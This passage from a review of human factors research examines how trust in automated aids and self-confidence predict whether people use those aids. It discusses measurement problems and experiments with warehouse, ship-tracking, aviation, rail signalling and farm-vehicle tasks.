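where *r* is the average reliability of the two ratings and ρ is their correlation. If *r* is 0.8 and the ratings are unrelated, the difference is as reliable as the ratings. If ρ is 0.6, its reliability is only 0.5, because subtraction removes much of what the ratings have in common and keeps the errors of both. A correlation of 0.32 between such a noisy difference and use of the aid would correspond to about 0.45 with perfect measurement. Some of the weakness of the comparison as a predictor could therefore come from how researchers measure it.

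To avoid this problem, Patton asked participants how far they agreed that the automation was better than them at the task, and that they were better than the automation. If people make the comparison consciously, asking them about it directly should predict behaviour at least as well as subtracting one rating from the other. The direct question did somewhat worse, with a correlation of 0.24 instead of 0.32. People may not have a ready answer to it, or the trust rating may capture something besides relative ability, such as how comfortable a person is with the aid.

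### Whether a 7 for trust equals a 7 for self-confidence

In the warehouse, participants rated their self-confidence at about 6.4 out of 10 and their trust in the aid at about 5.4. Taken literally, the comparison predicts that the typical participant would work by hand, but between 55% and 60% chose the aid.

One explanation is that people favoured automation for some other reason, which the logistic curve would represent as a negative bias *b*. Another is that equal scores on the two scales don't mean equal ability. The trust score combined four questions about the automated system, including Muir's predictability, dependability and faith, while self-confidence was a single question about doing the truck task by hand. A participant might give a warning light a 5 because it can only signal "dispatch", and give themselves a 7 because the task is simple, without believing they would catch more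 trucks alone.

The two explanations make the same predictions, because a constant shift in how people use one scale has the same effect on the curve as a constant bias. Researchers can therefore use *T* − *SC* to predict whether one person is more likely to use the aid than another, but the sign of the difference is weak evidence of which party a person thinks is better. Measuring both ratings in a common unit would solve much of the problem. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students how many errors an aid would make on the next 200 slides, and researchers could ask people the same question about themselves.

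### Ratings that follow the choice

In the warehouse experiment, participants rated their trust and self-confidence only after they had chosen and worked through the next block. Patton chose this order so that the questions would not prompt people to think about trust when they decided. But people may adjust their ratings to justify the choice, as the forecasters who bet on themselves may have done. By the time they gave their ratings, they had also had another block of practice by hand or experience with the aid, depending on their choice.

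Either process could produce the observed pattern even if nobody had compared anything beforehand. Both ship experiments have the same weakness, because participants gave their ratings after the trials in which they could choose. In the second experiment, they gave ratings only once, at the end.

People who rate their trust in themselves and in the aid before choosing between them may feel obliged to act consistently with their ratings. People who give ratings afterwards may adjust them to justify their choice. Researchers could test for these effects by randomly assigning half of the participants to give ratings before the choice and half afterwards. If the ratings predicted choices equally well in both groups, neither effect would be a likely explanation for the link.

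An experiment that changes one of the two beliefs gives stronger evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues gave some forecasters an easier target, which raised their self-confidence and made them less likely to choose the statistical model. In the third ship experiment, participants' average self-confidence fell from 3.31 with 2 ships to 2.43 with 15, while their trust stayed at 3.2 and they used the aid much more. But the number of ships also changed the task itself, so this does not show that lower self-confidence caused the increase in use.

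### Differences between people and changes within one person

Nearly all the evidence so far compares people with one another, but the theory is about what each person does as their beliefs change. These can give different results. Suppose one operator has a self-confidence of 8 and trust that alternates between 7 and 9, and another has a self-confidence of 4 and trust that alternates between 3 and 5. Each uses the controller exactly when trust is higher than self-confidence, so comparing the two ratings at each moment predicts every choice. But both operators use the controller half the time, although the first has twice as much trust on average, so comparing the operators would suggest that trust has no effect. The average difference between trust and self-confidence is zero for both, so comparing the operators on that measure would not show an effect either.

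A correlation across people can also arise from fixed personal biases, even if nobody ever changes mode, so a designer can learn little from it about whether operators will take over after a fault.

Patton reviewed experiments that varied an aid's reliability and found that trust and use consistently rose and fell with it. Three of the experiments also found that trust partly accounted for the effect of reliability on behaviour. Trust may therefore matter more when an aid gets better or worse than the average correlation suggests. But the studies rarely reported how trust and use were related, so Patton could not calculate the strength of the relationship.

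### Workload, effort, risk and responsibility

People may also hand over a task because they have too much else to do. Riley found that task difficulty did not affect the choice, and the warehouse experiment had a similar result. When the package codes became harder to tell apart, participants matched fewer correctly (81% instead of 93%) and dispatched fewer trucks on time (57% instead of 63%), but they did not choose the aid significantly more or less often. Their self-confidence hardly changed either. They may not have noticed that the harder package task was making them worse with the trucks, in which case relative trust predicts no change in how often they chose the aid.

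Difficulty did matter when it affected the automated task. In the third experiment, participants used the aid in 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Trust minus self-confidence also rose, from −0.11 to 0.97 and 1.18. More ships might therefore have increased use only by lowering self-confidence, so Patton included both in one regression. The number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use when the other was held constant, but trust was no longer a significant predictor. Participants' own ratings of difficulty and workload did not improve the prediction. Having more ships on the screen made people want help for some reason beyond what they could report about their workload or ability.

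Effort may be one reason people use an aid they don't think they need. Following 28 ships is tiring, and somebody may want the aid's highlighting even if they think they could manage without it. Patton gives the example of drivers who switch on a self-driving system so they can eat breakfast on the way to work. They may be quite sure that they drive better than the car. They are comparing driving with monitoring, and a rating of ability does not measure how much they would enjoy either.

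The experiments provide much less evidence about risk and responsibility. People took part for course credit or as online volunteers, and the simulated trucks and ships could not hurt anyone. In the warehouse, Patton counted every late or early dispatch as the participant's error, since the aid only gave warnings. People who will be blamed either way have no reason to hand over the task to avoid blame. They might have a reason if the aid acted by itself and its maker were liable for its mistakes. The reasons students gave for their coupon choices suggest that some people also keep a task because they want control or feel they ought to do it.

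Some of these motives, such as enjoying breakfast, are separate from relative trust, but workload acts partly through it, because it can lower self-confidence as well as make help more welcome. The available experiments can partly separate workload from self-confidence. However, none of them varied effort, risk or responsibility while holding ratings of trust and self-confidence constant, which would be needed to rank the motives.

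### Army aviators

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who had used the aid for less than an hour. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators handled four tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target with a joystick, and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

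The aviators' general tendency to trust automation predicted how much they trusted this system, but neither kind of trust predicted whether they used it. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no significant difference. The type of task did matter. Aviators handed over resource management on their own initiative in 87% of cases and tracking in 75%, but radio calls in only 37% and system monitoring in 35%. They followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload.

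Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that trust questionnaires are not enough to predict use. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a relationship of the usual size. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 reliably takes about 350 people. The experiment had 17, who gave one rating each, so it could have missed even a true correlation of nearly 0.5.

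The study also did not test relative trust, because it did not measure self-confidence. The aviators gave one trust score for the whole system after each trial, which cannot explain why the same person hands over tracking but keeps the radio. Relative trust might explain it, if aviators feel sure of handling radio calls and less sure of balancing resources under pressure. Effort might also explain it, since tracking needs constant attention while a radio call is short. Asking aviators to rate their trust and self-confidence separately for each task would be a simple way to find out.

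### Rail signallers and drivers of farm vehicles

British rail signallers work with decades-old automation that sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers remain responsible for the result, and can override single decisions, exclude a section of track or switch the whole system off. Researchers watched 21 signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time, recorded what they were doing every five seconds, and had them fill in a questionnaire about the automation.

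Most of the signallers considered the system less competent than themselves, so a single overall comparison would have led them to switch it off. The automation was off in only one of the 24 sessions. Signallers agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but many thought it did badly when trains were disrupted. They therefore let it handle routine work and intervened where they expected it to choose badly. Intervening took 9% of their time on average. Overall competence doesn't settle whether to use the system when the signaller can correct it at any point and has other things to do. Relative trust could still describe each intervention, if signallers compare their own next decision with the one they expect from the system.

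The signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system than those who intervened most, and said they understood it better. The two groups did not differ on whether it could signal trains as competently as a signaller. This was the statement closest to relative trust, but it compared the system with signallers in general, not with the person answering. The groups were also very small, with eight signallers in one and five in the other. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour and found nine significant differences, when about three would be likely by chance.

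Trust cannot explain all the variation in even one person's behaviour. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two days when everything ran smoothly, and intervened far more on one day than on the other. He filled in the questionnaire only once, so nobody knows whether his opinion of the system had changed. But a stable attitude to the automation or to his own skill would not predict such a difference.

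Experience may also change the comparison. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people drive a simulated agricultural vehicle with an imperfect collision-warning system. Those who had operated such vehicles before were less likely to rely on its alarms. Greater self-confidence could explain this, and would fit the finding that national security professionals gave less weight to forecasting advice than the public did. But experienced drivers may also have learned to look for themselves before reacting to any alarm, out of habit and without judging whether they or the system were more reliable.
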